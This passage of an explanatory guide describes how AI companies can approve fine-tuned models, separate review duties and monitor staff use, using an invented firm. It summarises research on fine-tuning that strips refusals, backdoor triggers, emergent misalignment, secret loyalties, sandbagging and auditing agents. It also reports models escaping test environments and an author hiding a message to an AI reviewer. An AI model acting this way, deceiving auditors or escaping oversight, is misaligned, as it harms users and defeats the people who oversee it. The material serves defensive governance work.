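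Publishing prompts is weakest against an insider who means to evade review. If staff upload prompts by hand, the insider won't upload the edit. Automatic publication from the live servers, as Willison proposed, would close this gap for prompts but would still omit flags, classifier thresholds and weights. For example, a reader of Anthropic's published prompts in 2025 could not have learned from them about its internal-use flag.

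Some companies may worry that publishing a prompt helps people get around their safeguards. That is a fair reason to withhold a line describing how a filter recognises abuse, but a weak reason to hide the whole prompt, since users often extract prompts anyway. Fernhill publishes each version automatically when it goes live and marks any line it withholds, so readers can at least see when a hidden instruction appears or changes.

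## Approving fine-tuned and reduced-safeguard models

Reviewers can't check a fine-tuned model by reading it, as they can a new line in a prompt. Comparing its weights with those of its parent, the model it was trained from, shows which weights changed but not how the answers will change. Fernhill, the invented company from the earlier examples, runs full safety tests on fine-tuned models only before a public launch, so a researcher can run an untested one on the research servers. This is risky because experiments since 2023 show that fine-tuned models often don't inherit their parents' safety.

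### Losing refusals by accident

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited. They had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 and measured the share that got the worst score. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised that share from 5.5% to 31.8%. The same fine-tuning raised it from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 chat model from Meta.

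Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected, so an average over all categories could hide a large loss of safety in one of them. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times its starting rate.

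Newer models can lose their refusals too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that refused almost every harmful request. After training on just 100 harmless examples, the models complied with up to 85.7% of those requests, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. An engineer who checked only whether the model could still do its job might notice little change.

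To find the cause, Guo and colleagues also copied internal signals between the original and fine-tuned versions of a model. They found that the final layer largely determined whether the model refused or complied. The fine-tuned model still seemed to detect harmful requests, but this no longer led it to refuse. That would explain why a few safety examples could restore the refusals.

Other researchers have found much smaller effects. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models on harmless data and followed them through five passes. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common. The two larger models, with 8 billion parameters each, finished about as safe as they started. Of the two smaller models, one became less safe and the other became safer.

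Vishnubhotla and colleagues also show that safety tests can give misleading results. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety questions with a single letter, and the classifier judging them marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The choice of test questions and judge could also change the conclusion. Harmless training data therefore doesn't tell a company whether a particular model has stopped refusing harmful requests. The company has to test the finished model and its parent with the same questions and judge, and have someone read a sample of the answers.

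Safety classifiers need approval too, because staff also fine-tune them. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning of a safety classifier, the overall success rate of attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. A company that updates its classifier this way could weaken the protection on every model that relies on it.

### Bad behaviour far from the training subject

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves when nobody asks it for anything harmful. Researchers first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. When they asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave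 violent advice or praised Nazi ideas. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, as well as their content. A reviewer skimming the data would struggle to spot this problem, because they would have to notice that thousands of plausible answers were subtly bad for the user.

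A refusal test could miss the problem, because the models trained on flawed code typically still refused openly harmful requests. Ordinary questions can miss it too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of flawed code and normal, helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the figure reached 25% when the questions asked for an answer formatted like the training data. Some of a company's test questions should therefore resemble the model's fine-tuning data.

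Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report the newest and broadest measurements in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Their score for each behaviour is (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the parent model's rate of the behaviour and *r′* is the fine-tuned model's rate. This gives the increase as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5.

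Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. Qwen's score may be near zero only because the training method reached less of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination once, so they can't say how much a second run would differ.

Two of their results are relevant to approval. When they trained models on the same questions with good answers, behaviour barely changed, which suggests that the content of the data matters more than training itself. They also found that models with the same overall score can behave differently. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions most researchers use, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. The approval test should therefore report each behaviour separately.

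### Checks on customers and checks on staff

Several developers let customers fine-tune their models through an online service. The customer uploads data, the developer runs the training, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites OpenAI and Microsoft for the usual checks: filters on the training data, tests of the finished model, and monitoring of its use.

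Checks on fine-tuning have been weak at times. In 2023, OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. GPT-4 flagged all of them when given the usage policy and asked to judge them. Qi and colleagues reported this to OpenAI, which may have tightened its screening since. But the eight kinds of attack that Egler and colleagues tested two years later also got past the existing defences.

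Developers have published much less about what happens when an employee fine-tunes a model. The employee may have the weights and training code, and so may never go through the customer-facing service or its filters. In its survey questions on internal deployment, the Future of Life Institute did not ask who approves such a model. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators how many employees and contractors have fine-tuning access, and acknowledge that some of their advice on insiders goes beyond current practice.

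Delaney and colleagues mention one relevant check. Before Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, the company carried out a 24-hour review that included checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. An outsider can't tell from this what happens when a researcher fine-tunes the model a week later.

### An approval procedure

Fernhill's 25 researchers train hundreds of experimental models a year, and full tests on all of them would stop the research. A researcher may therefore run an unapproved model alone, on a closed server that logs every request and deletes the model after 14 days. Before anyone else uses the model, or any product or agent connects to it, it has to go through these steps:

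1. The training system registers the model, its parent and the author. It fills in these fields itself, since an author might forget one or lie.
2. It also records the source of all the training data, including which model wrote any of it. This matters because, as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes, a model can pick up misalignment by training on number sequences that a misaligned model generated, even after researchers filter out numbers with bad associations.
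3. Someone other than the author runs the misuse, refusal and behaviour tests on the new model and the parent, with the same settings and judge.
4. An approver who did not train the model permits it for a named use. Moving it to another product needs a new approval.
5. The approver signs the exact file. Software calculates a short fingerprint from the weights, which changes if even one number does, and the live servers refuse any file whose fingerprint has no valid signature.
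6. The approval expires after six months, or earlier if Fernhill retires the parent.

A signature proves only that the servers are running the file that Fernhill tested. Engineers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which creates a new file that has to be tested again. Many fine-tuned models consist of a small add-on file that works with the parent model's weights. The signature then has to cover both files, because the same add-on may behave differently on another parent.

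Fernhill compares each model with its nearest ancestor that passed the full launch tests. If it compared each model only with its immediate parent, five successive models could each lower the refusal rate by two percentage points and still pass, leaving the fifth ten points below the model customers first received.

### A worked example

Omar Reyes, a Fernhill researcher, fine-tunes the chatbot on 8,000 old support conversations so that it handles billing questions better. The original model passed the full launch tests, so Fernhill compares the new one with it. A tester sends both models 1,000 prohibited requests, 200 in each of five areas. Fernhill rejects a fine-tuned model if its refusal rate is more than 2 percentage points below the original's overall or more than 5 points below it in any area. The limit for a single area is looser because, with only 200 requests, chance alone can move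 the result by two or three points.

| Requests refused | Parent | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons (of 200) | 199 | 196 | 199 | 199 |
| Malware (of 200) | 195 | 176 | 194 | 194 |
| Fraud (of 200) | 194 | 168 | 181 | 193 |
| Harassment (of 200) | 192 | 184 | 193 | 192 |
| Self-harm (of 200) | 190 | 186 | 192 | 191 |
| Total (of 1,000) | 970 | 910 | 959 | 969 |
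| Refusal rate | 97.0% | 91.0% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Result | | Rejected | Rejected | Passed |

The first version fails by a wide margin, with a refusal rate 6 points below the parent model's. Reyes adds 400 examples of refusals and trains again. The second version is only 1.1 points below the parent overall, but its refusal rate for fraud requests has fallen from 97% to 90.5%, a larger drop than the limit allows. Thousands of training conversations about cards and refunds may have taught the model to help with anything involving a payment. He adds examples of refusing payment fraud requests, and the third version passes.

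Reyes has now seen the results three times and may have unintentionally fitted the model to those 1,000 requests, so the tester repeats the test with 1,000 requests that no researcher has seen. The parent model refuses 968 and the new model refuses 961, and no area exceeds its limit.

The tester also checks that the new model, which refuses more often, doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. Out of 500 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, the parent model refuses 15 and the new model refuses 19. Fernhill allows a rise of up to 2 percentage points, or 10 requests.

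The behaviour test has 300 innocent questions, half of them written like customers' billing messages, and each model answers every question ten times. Of 3,000 answers each, the parent gives 4 that are harmful or deceptive and the new model gives 7. That is 3 more than the parent, and Fernhill allows 15 more. The tester breaks the count down by behaviour and reads 50 random answers to check that they are sensible. The approver then signs the file for billing questions in the support chat.

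Fernhill's limits are judgment calls, and no research establishes that a 2-point loss is safe. A company should write down its limits before it sees any results, because an approver under pressure to launch could easily rationalize a loss of 2.5 points.

### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model, which researchers use to measure what a model can do, would fail Fernhill's refusal test by design. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a virology trial that compared people using it with people who had an older Claude model or no AI help. Anthropic also used helpful-only versions to test how well the model could evade safeguards and run influence operations.

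These models need tighter controls than an ordinary exemption because the protection is missing from the weights. When an evaluator's exemption from a filter expires, the filter comes back on, but a copy of a helpful-only model stays helpful-only wherever someone runs it.

Fernhill gives evaluators access to reduced-safeguard models for a stated test, for up to 30 days at a time. Some companies in the Future of Life Institute's survey also reported time limits. Fernhill keeps these models on separate servers that don't accept customer keys or ordinary staff logins, have no internet access, and log every request and answer. The models don't appear in the menu of the staff chat tool, so nobody can choose one by mistake. Evaluators can send requests but can't download the weights. If a fine-tuned model fails the refusal test but researchers still want to study it, Fernhill moves it to the same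 servers.

Delaney and colleagues advise reporting how many employees and contractors can use models with reduced safeguards. They also advise separate counts for fine-tuning access and for access to weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Separate counts matter because someone with fine-tuning access may be able to remove a model's refusals without having permission to use a helpful-only model. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

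At Fernhill, 12 evaluators can use the helpful-only models, and 25 researchers could make similar ones. As many as 37 people, plus the administrators of both systems, could therefore have access to such a model. Fernhill can't reduce that number to 12 without stopping research, but it can make sure that the training system records every run and that a researcher's own model stays on the closed server.

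### Deliberate tampering

Accidental damage tends to show up in tests because nobody is trying to hide it, but an insider who tampers with a model may know what the tests contain. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect sabotage to be fairly easy to detect because it lowers the model's scores on capability tests.

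The best-known insider case at an AI developer involved sabotage. In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said its commercial models were unaffected and denied reports that the interference had disrupted thousands of chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. It later sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

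ByteDance said little publicly about how the interference worked, so it is unclear which control failed. But an approval step for finished models would have come too late to protect the training run. A company also has to limit who can change a shared training system, and those limits should cover interns and contractors.

Subversion is harder to find because the model may behave normally almost all the time. Qi and colleagues built one model that gave the worst-scoring answers to 4.2% of harmful requests in an ordinary test, compared with 1.8% for the original model. When the requests included a hidden trigger, the rate was 63.3%. Fernhill would probably have caught that model with its 2-point limit, but only narrowly, and the ordinary test didn't show how much worse the model became when triggered.

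Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents can find such changes. Egler and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 the training data, the parent model and the fine-tuned model, and asked for a risk score. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless models, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious ones. When it could only query the two models, it caught 1.4%. Access to the training data alone raised that to 23.1%. This is a strong reason for the training system itself to record the data, since an insider could otherwise give the auditor a clean substitute.

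The 56.2% detection rate is shaky because it rests on 160 audits of eight malicious models and 100 audits of five harmless ones, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. Detection at the same threshold fell to 4.2% when Egler and colleagues removed one of the agent's tools, the ability to run code. Some harmless models also scored high because training had accidentally weakened them, though a company would want to know about those anyway.

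In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model without seeing its training data, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool helped most with models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. Most of the benefit disappeared with models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

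A company would face a harder problem than this agent did. The agent was told that every model had something to find, so the experiment did not measure false alarms on clean models. The agent also had ten guesses, which is a lot if each one could start an investigation of a colleague. However, both studies used auditors well behind the best models available now, and a current model would probably do better.

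Suppose a large developer fine-tunes 1,000 models a year, insiders have tampered with 10 of them, and its auditor performs as well as the one Egler and colleagues tested. The auditor would catch five or six of the 10 and raise about ten false alarms among the other 990. Roughly a third of the alarms would be real, so investigating each one would be worthwhile. But four or five of the tampered models would pass. Fernhill therefore uses the audit only as a reason to hold a model back, and the author of a model that passes must still complete all the other steps.

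## Separating the power to make, approve and release a change

The approval steps at Fernhill, the invented company from the earlier examples, protect users only if the author of a change can't also approve it or release it by another route. Accountants have long dealt with the same problem. A clerk who can add a supplier to the books, approve its invoices and send the payments can invent a supplier and collect the money. Companies therefore give these tasks to different people and have someone else compare the books with the bank statement. A clerk then needs an accomplice to steal this way, and colleagues have a chance to notice mistakes.

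Computer security adopted the idea as separation of duties. In control AC-5, NIST asks organisations to write down which duties need separating and to set permissions to match. One of its examples is that staff who administer access should not also administer audit records. Someone who did both could grant themselves a permission and delete the evidence. NIST also warns that breaches of this separation can span several systems. An engineer who writes prompts in one tool and approves them in another might look harmless to anyone who checks only one tool.

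A related control, AC-3(2), requires two authorised people to approve certain commands before the system carries them out. A company can have two-person approval without much separation of duties. For example, two engineers on the chatbot team might approve each other's edits when both want the chatbot to be fast and neither is responsible for the usage policy.

### A release pipeline

Fernhill divides the work among three people and a piece of software whenever a change is high risk or involves a new model.

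| Role | Who holds it | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Any engineer or researcher | Propose a change and revise it | Approve it, or write to the live servers |
| Policy reviewer | Six members of the safety team | Accept or reject the change under the usage policy | Edit the change |
| Approver | Eight senior engineers, never from the author's team | Accept or reject the change after seeing the test results | Overrule the policy reviewer |
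| Release system | Software with its own login | Put an approved version on the live servers | Release anything that lacks either approval |

The policy reviewer can't edit the change because a reviewer who rewrote it would be judging their own work.

Suppose Tomas Lind, an engineer, wants to raise the fraud classifier's blocking threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 because banks complain that it blocks answers to their questions about scams. Tests show that wrongful blocks would fall by half, but the classifier would miss 9% of requests for help committing fraud, up from 4%. The policy reviewer rejects the change. Lind then proposes 0.84, which would cut wrongful blocks by a quarter and raise the miss rate to 5%, and the reviewer accepts. The approver checks that the tests used the current model and that Fernhill can reverse the change before accepting it.

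The release system now checks that both approvals are for this exact version and destination. It also checks that the author, reviewer and approver are three different people who all still hold their roles. If Lind has changed 0.84 to 0.94 in the meantime, by accident or on purpose, the versions no longer match and the release fails.

No employee's login can write to the live servers. If engineers kept that ability, they could choose whether to use the pipeline.

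Fernhill makes about 25 high-risk changes a week. If each of the two people who check a change spends 20 minutes on it, the checks take about 17 hours of staff time a week, and authors also have to wait.

### Precedents at Google and in open standards

Google has run a system like this for years. Google (2019) described it as a protection against insider risk, which it defined to include an outsider who has taken over an employee's login. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the system works. Borg is the software that controls which programs run on Google's servers, and it starts more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week.

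At least one engineer other than the author reviews most code. A locked-down build system then turns the code into a program and signs a certificate recording what went into it. When someone asks Borg to run the program, Borg checks it against a written policy for that service. If the program doesn't meet the policy, Borg doesn't start it or issue the credentials it would need to reach other services, even if the person asking is otherwise authorised. By default, settings supplied at launch, including flag values, need the same review as code. Changing the policy also requires a review, so an engineer can't remove a rule alone. At least once a day, another check looks for running programs that no longer meet their policies and notifies their owners.

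The system shows that a very large company can make review compulsory and still release software constantly. Google gives no figures for how many harmful changes the system has stopped. Most of Google's teams also already shared one code repository and one build system, an advantage that many companies lack.

An AI company would find two gaps. First, Google says that human review before release doesn't suit some work, notably the repeated small revisions made while developing machine-learning code. It uses other controls for that work but doesn't name them. Second, although the check covers settings supplied when a program starts, the program might later read its system prompt from a database, and someone could presumably edit that prompt without triggering the check. Fernhill closes the second gap by letting only the release system write to the prompt database.

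Google contributed the main ideas to Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open specification. SLSA's *Source* requirements have four levels. The lowest requires only version control, and the highest requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, the copy of the code that a company has chosen to guard. The approval must cover the final version, so any edit made during the review needs review too. Each approval applies only to one context, much as Fernhill approves a fine-tuned model only for a named use.

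SLSA also requires the software to show reviewers clearly what will change. That works for a prompt but not for model weights, so Fernhill's reviewers rely on the test results when they review a new model.

In one experiment, a researcher tried to slip deliberate vulnerabilities into Linux, the open-source operating system. According to SLSA's table of threats, two-person review caught most of them but not all.

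Proposals written for AI companies have concentrated on theft of model weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known report on it in 2024. The report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and sets out five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. RAND's newsletter lists steps companies can take right away, including cutting the number of people authorised to access weights, setting up insider-threat programmes and hiring outsiders to stage attacks. A separate RAND list of controls adds encryption and access based on a person's role and privileges.

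An employee who copies the weights to a laptop bypasses the release pipeline, because copying doesn't change or release anything. Fernhill therefore also requires two people to approve any copy of the weights that leaves its servers.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer passes 20% of bad changes. If two reviewers judge independently, both pass a bad change 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But the second reviewer may agree just because a respected colleague has approved the change. If that happens half the time, the second reviewer passes 60% of the bad changes that got past the first (all of the half they copy, and 20% of the other half). The pair then passes 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of bad changes.

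In general, if each reviewer misses a share *p* of bad changes and the second copies the first a share *c* of the time, the pair misses *p*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*]. For a company with 50 bad changes a year and *p* at 20%, the results are:

| How the company reviews changes | Share of bad changes that pass | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10 |
| Two, and the second always copies | 20% | 10 |
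| Two, and the second copies half the time | 12% | 6 |
| Two independent reviewers | 4% | 2 |

If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time, the company loses half the benefit of the second review. A single reviewer with enough time to cut their misses from 20% to 12% would achieve the same result and might be cheaper.

Reviewers can also miss the same bad changes without copying each other. Suppose 10% of bad changes are impossible to spot from what reviewers see, for example because a flag's effect depends on code elsewhere. If each reviewer misses one in nine of the rest, a single reviewer still misses 20% overall. But two independent reviewers miss about 11%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring that below 10%. Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second would not help catch these changes, but a behavioural test might.

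A company can find out which problem it has by planting harmless test changes that break the rules and recording which reviewers approve them. If each reviewer misses about 20% and both miss about 12%, their errors are linked, because independent reviewers would both miss only about 4%. Reading the missed changes should show why. The release system has to block the planted changes even if both reviewers approve them.

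Fernhill doesn't show the approver and the policy reviewer each other's decisions until both have decided, except that the approver learns whether the policy reviewer has rejected the change. The two also look for different things, so they should make fewer of the same mistakes than two engineers reading the same code.

### How approval breaks down

These figures hold only if reviewers try to find bad changes. A reviewer with 40 changes and two hours has three minutes for each, and will start to approve them unread. Anthropic had a version of this problem by spring 2026, when it was producing training environments for its models faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but people had to judge each flag and sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms. In April the company froze changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the review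 process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them.

Fernhill limits each reviewer to 12 high-risk changes a day, which is less disruptive than a month's freeze to catch up. Before reviewers see the author's description of a change, Fernhill asks them to write a sentence on what users will notice. When the queue is full, authors wait or the company trains another reviewer.

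Separation of duties does little against two people who collude. NIST suggests rotating the duty of approval, and Fernhill's software picks the approver at random. If one of the eight approvers would pass anything for a friend, an author who could choose the approver would succeed every time, but random selection cuts the chance to one in eight. An author who could withdraw a change and submit it again would have about an even chance of drawing the friend within five tries, so the software keeps the same approver for a resubmitted change. Rotation also requires enough qualified approvers. NIST expects both people to have the skill to judge the change, so if only two engineers understand a classifier, the company has to train more people or accept that the same two will always approve each other's work.

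Administrators are a harder problem because they can edit the rules themselves. SLSA defines an administrator as someone who can change both the security policy and the history of past changes. It recommends that deleting history require an administrator and at least one other trusted person. It also restarts a control's record after any lapse, so a company that switches off review for an afternoon can't claim that review was continuous. Fernhill keeps its approval rules in a file, and changes to that file go through the pipeline like any other high-risk change. It also copies every log to a system that its administrators can't reach.

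Someone must still be able to repair the pipeline when it fails. Fernhill keeps a master login that needs two physical keys. If only two people held keys and each was unreachable 10% of the time, the company could use the login 81% of the time. With three holders, any two of whom are enough, that rises to 97%, but three pairs of people could misuse the login instead of one.

Emergency access is designed to skip approval, so it is the easiest way to avoid it. NIST notes that two-person approval can be a risk when public safety depends on an immediate response. Its control AC-3(10) provides for a recorded override, limited to defined conditions and roles. At Google, a developer can skip the release check with an emergency flag but must give a reason. The system saves a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the service's owners.

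Staff may come to prefer the emergency route. When an urgent change at Fernhill goes beyond what an on-call engineer may do alone, the engineer needs one colleague's agreement but not the policy reviewer's. The change then expires at noon the next day unless it has passed ordinary review. Expiry could bring back the original fault, so the software warns the team two hours beforehand. Fernhill also counts emergencies by team. If one team declares ten in a month and the others declare one each, either its product is unusually fragile or its reviewers are too slow. Banning emergency changes would not fix either problem.

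A start-up with four employees may have too few people to separate these roles. It can pay an outside reviewer, who will need access to confidential work. It can also delay each high-risk change by a day and automatically notify everyone in the company. The delay gives colleagues a chance to object, although they may be too busy to look. At the least, a start-up can keep its logs with an outside provider and have someone other than the author of a change read them each week. This won't stop a harmful change, but it should help someone find it sooner.

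### When the order comes from the top

The pipeline depends on reviewers being free to reject a change. A chief executive who can dismiss the policy reviewer may be able to get a change approved through pressure, without tampering with the software.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees e-mailed top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The employees were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to an automated summary that The Straits Times published with the article, OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported issues.

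The employees were raising a concern about how the company ran its tests, and nobody had asked them to approve a change. It is also uncertain whether better monitoring would have prevented the escapes. Still, the case shows why the default matters. When the employees failed to persuade an executive to act, the tests continued. If the tests had needed approval from someone responsible for security, they would have stopped until the executives answered the objection or overruled it on the record.

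Leaders need the power to overrule reviewers, who may be wrong or too cautious. Fernhill's chief executive can change the usage policy, and reviewers then apply the new version. The chief executive can also overrule a rejection, but only by giving reasons in writing, which the release system sends to the board a day before the change goes live. Like everyone else, the chief executive has a login without administrator rights. Only the board can dismiss a policy reviewer or cut their pay.

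These rules make a poor reviewer harder to remove, and the board may have no member who understands a classifier threshold. If the chief executive controls the board, as some founders do, the rules offer little protection, and only someone outside the company can provide a real check.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and other workers, who could refuse. AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber-offence could do that work instead. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from their research organisation, Forethought, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and says that one could happen even in established democracies.

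Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would go on serving that person after other people began to rely on it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities, either because their company is far ahead of its rivals or because they control access within it.

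Giving a model a secret loyalty would involve the same permissions as ordinary insider misuse, because a staff member would be changing the model. So would a leader's use of a powerful model without its safeguards, because the leader would be granting themselves an exemption. Some of the checks that Davidson and colleagues propose are therefore familiar. They want developers to write rules against helping anyone seize power, train models to follow those rules, and audit models for secret loyalties. They also want several independent institutions to have access to advanced capabilities, so that no small group has sole control of them. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Davidson also discusses monitoring, interfaces that limit what each user can do with a model, and using AI to preserve checks and balances. A limited interface would constrain a chief executive only if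 the company allowed no private way around it.

This argument is about what more capable AI would make possible. It isn't based on a known attempt, and a company can't use it to estimate how likely one is. But it is a reason to set up the checks early, because a leader who already had exclusive control could refuse them.

One objection is that the checks could themselves become a means of taking power. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested, without fully endorsing the idea, that cynical leaders might cite the danger of a coup to install allies as supervisors of AI companies, or to speed up the race between the United States and China. Someone replied, agreeing that fear of a rival's takeover can make people want more power themselves, but arguing that only one person or a small group can win such a contest, so almost anyone who joins should expect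 to lose. On that view, most people would do better to support checks that bind everyone.

Leaders might have reasons to accept shared checks, but one of them could still fill the body that runs the checks with allies. A company can make that harder by dividing the power to appoint that body's members. At Fernhill, management chooses the approvers and the board's independent directors choose the policy reviewers, so an executive would have to win over both groups.

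### Whether an AI agent counts as a second person

If an executive replaced both groups with AI agents that followed the executive's instructions, the records would still list two approvals for each change, but one person would control both. An engineer can create the same problem without bad intent by asking one agent to write a change and another to review it.

AI agents increasingly work with staff permissions. By April 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access control and monitoring. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that an AI model with authorised access can leak, sabotage or make mistakes just as a human insider can. Most American government rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models. Apollo Research wants agencies to test such models under adversarial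 conditions, monitor them continuously, and decide in advance which behaviour will make them revoke a model's access. The memorandum is about national security, but its recommendations would suit an AI company equally well. Most of its evidence comes from experiments, which Apollo Research says don't necessarily predict how models behave in real use.

An agent can pose the same risks as an insider without being qualified to approve a change. SLSA fairly clearly excludes agents as approvers, because it defines a trusted person as a human. A change needs either a trusted author and a different trusted reviewer, or two trusted reviewers. Two people therefore have to review a change that an agent submits under its own identity, but only one other person has to review it if it goes in under an engineer's name, even though the engineer may never have read it.

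SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that moves code between repositories, from two-person review, provided that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An AI agent that takes instructions from whichever engineer is using it would seem not to meet that condition.

The best argument for counting agents as reviewers is that they may find faults better than people do. If an agent misses 5% of bad changes, a person misses 20%, and their errors are independent, the pair misses 1%, while two people would miss 4%. The benefit mostly disappears when both reviewers are agents running on the same model, because they are likely to miss the same faults. If each misses 20% and the second repeats the first's judgement 90% of the time, the pair misses about 18%.

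Even an excellent agent has weaknesses as an approver that these figures don't measure. Anyone who can edit its instructions controls its vote on every change, so an insider could edit one file instead of recruiting several colleagues. An author can also hide a message to the agent in the change itself. A human reviewer can refuse an improper order and tell the board, and the company can hold the reviewer responsible afterwards. An agent might also refuse, but the person giving the order may be able to replace it with one that complies.

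Fernhill uses agents as extra reviewers and doesn't count them as people. Each agent has its own login, linked to the employee who gave it the task, and that employee counts as the author of whatever it produces. The policy reviewer and the approver must be two other people. No agent can approve a high-risk change or edit the approval rules. For low-risk code changes, an agent's approval is enough if the author can't change that agent's instructions and it runs on a different model from the one that wrote the code.

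Fernhill makes the exception for low-risk code because of the volume of changes. If its agents proposed 2,000 changes a day and a person spent ten minutes on each, the company would need about 42 full-time reviewers, out of 300 employees. If 2% of those changes were high risk, having two people each spend 20 minutes on all 40 would take about 27 hours of staff time a day. That is far more work than Fernhill's current 25 high-risk changes a week require, but it is possible with more reviewers. The arrangement depends on Fernhill's software putting each change in the right risk tier.

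Other companies may draw the line elsewhere, and outsiders currently have little way to tell where. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose what proportion of changes to their most advanced models' training systems are reviewed by a human expert, and how. Letting a model deploy code on its own is one of their examples of a use that a developer might prohibit.

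## Monitoring staff use and investigating suspected misuse

Approval rules apply when someone changes a model or asks for new access. An evaluator who already has access to a helpful-only model can misuse it without triggering a review. To find such cases, a company has to record how staff use its models and pick out a few bad sessions from a very large number of ordinary ones. It also has to do this without scaring employees out of warning it about safety problems.

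### What to record and how long to keep it

Fernhill, the invented company from the earlier examples, logs every staff session, meaning one continuous piece of work that a person or an agent does with a model. This entry concerns Ruth Adler, the evaluator with an exemption to test for help with toxins:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Ruth Adler, by personal login, from her own laptop |
| Started by | An agent that she launched at 9:10 |
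| Model | The new chatbot, with the fingerprint of its weights |
| Safeguards active | Biology classifier recording but not blocking; all others on |
| Exemption | The record of 2 March, for toxins |
| Content | Every request, answer and action |

The servers fill in the safeguards field based on what ran in the session, because a settings file shows only what should have run. At Anthropic, the internal-use flag turned off both alerts and blocking, but a field like this would still have shown that the biology classifier was off.

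The model's name can also be wrong if someone has pointed a server at different weights. By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a specific set of weights, and had started signing all the text that passes through its models internally. The signing had caught one rare, harmless fault.

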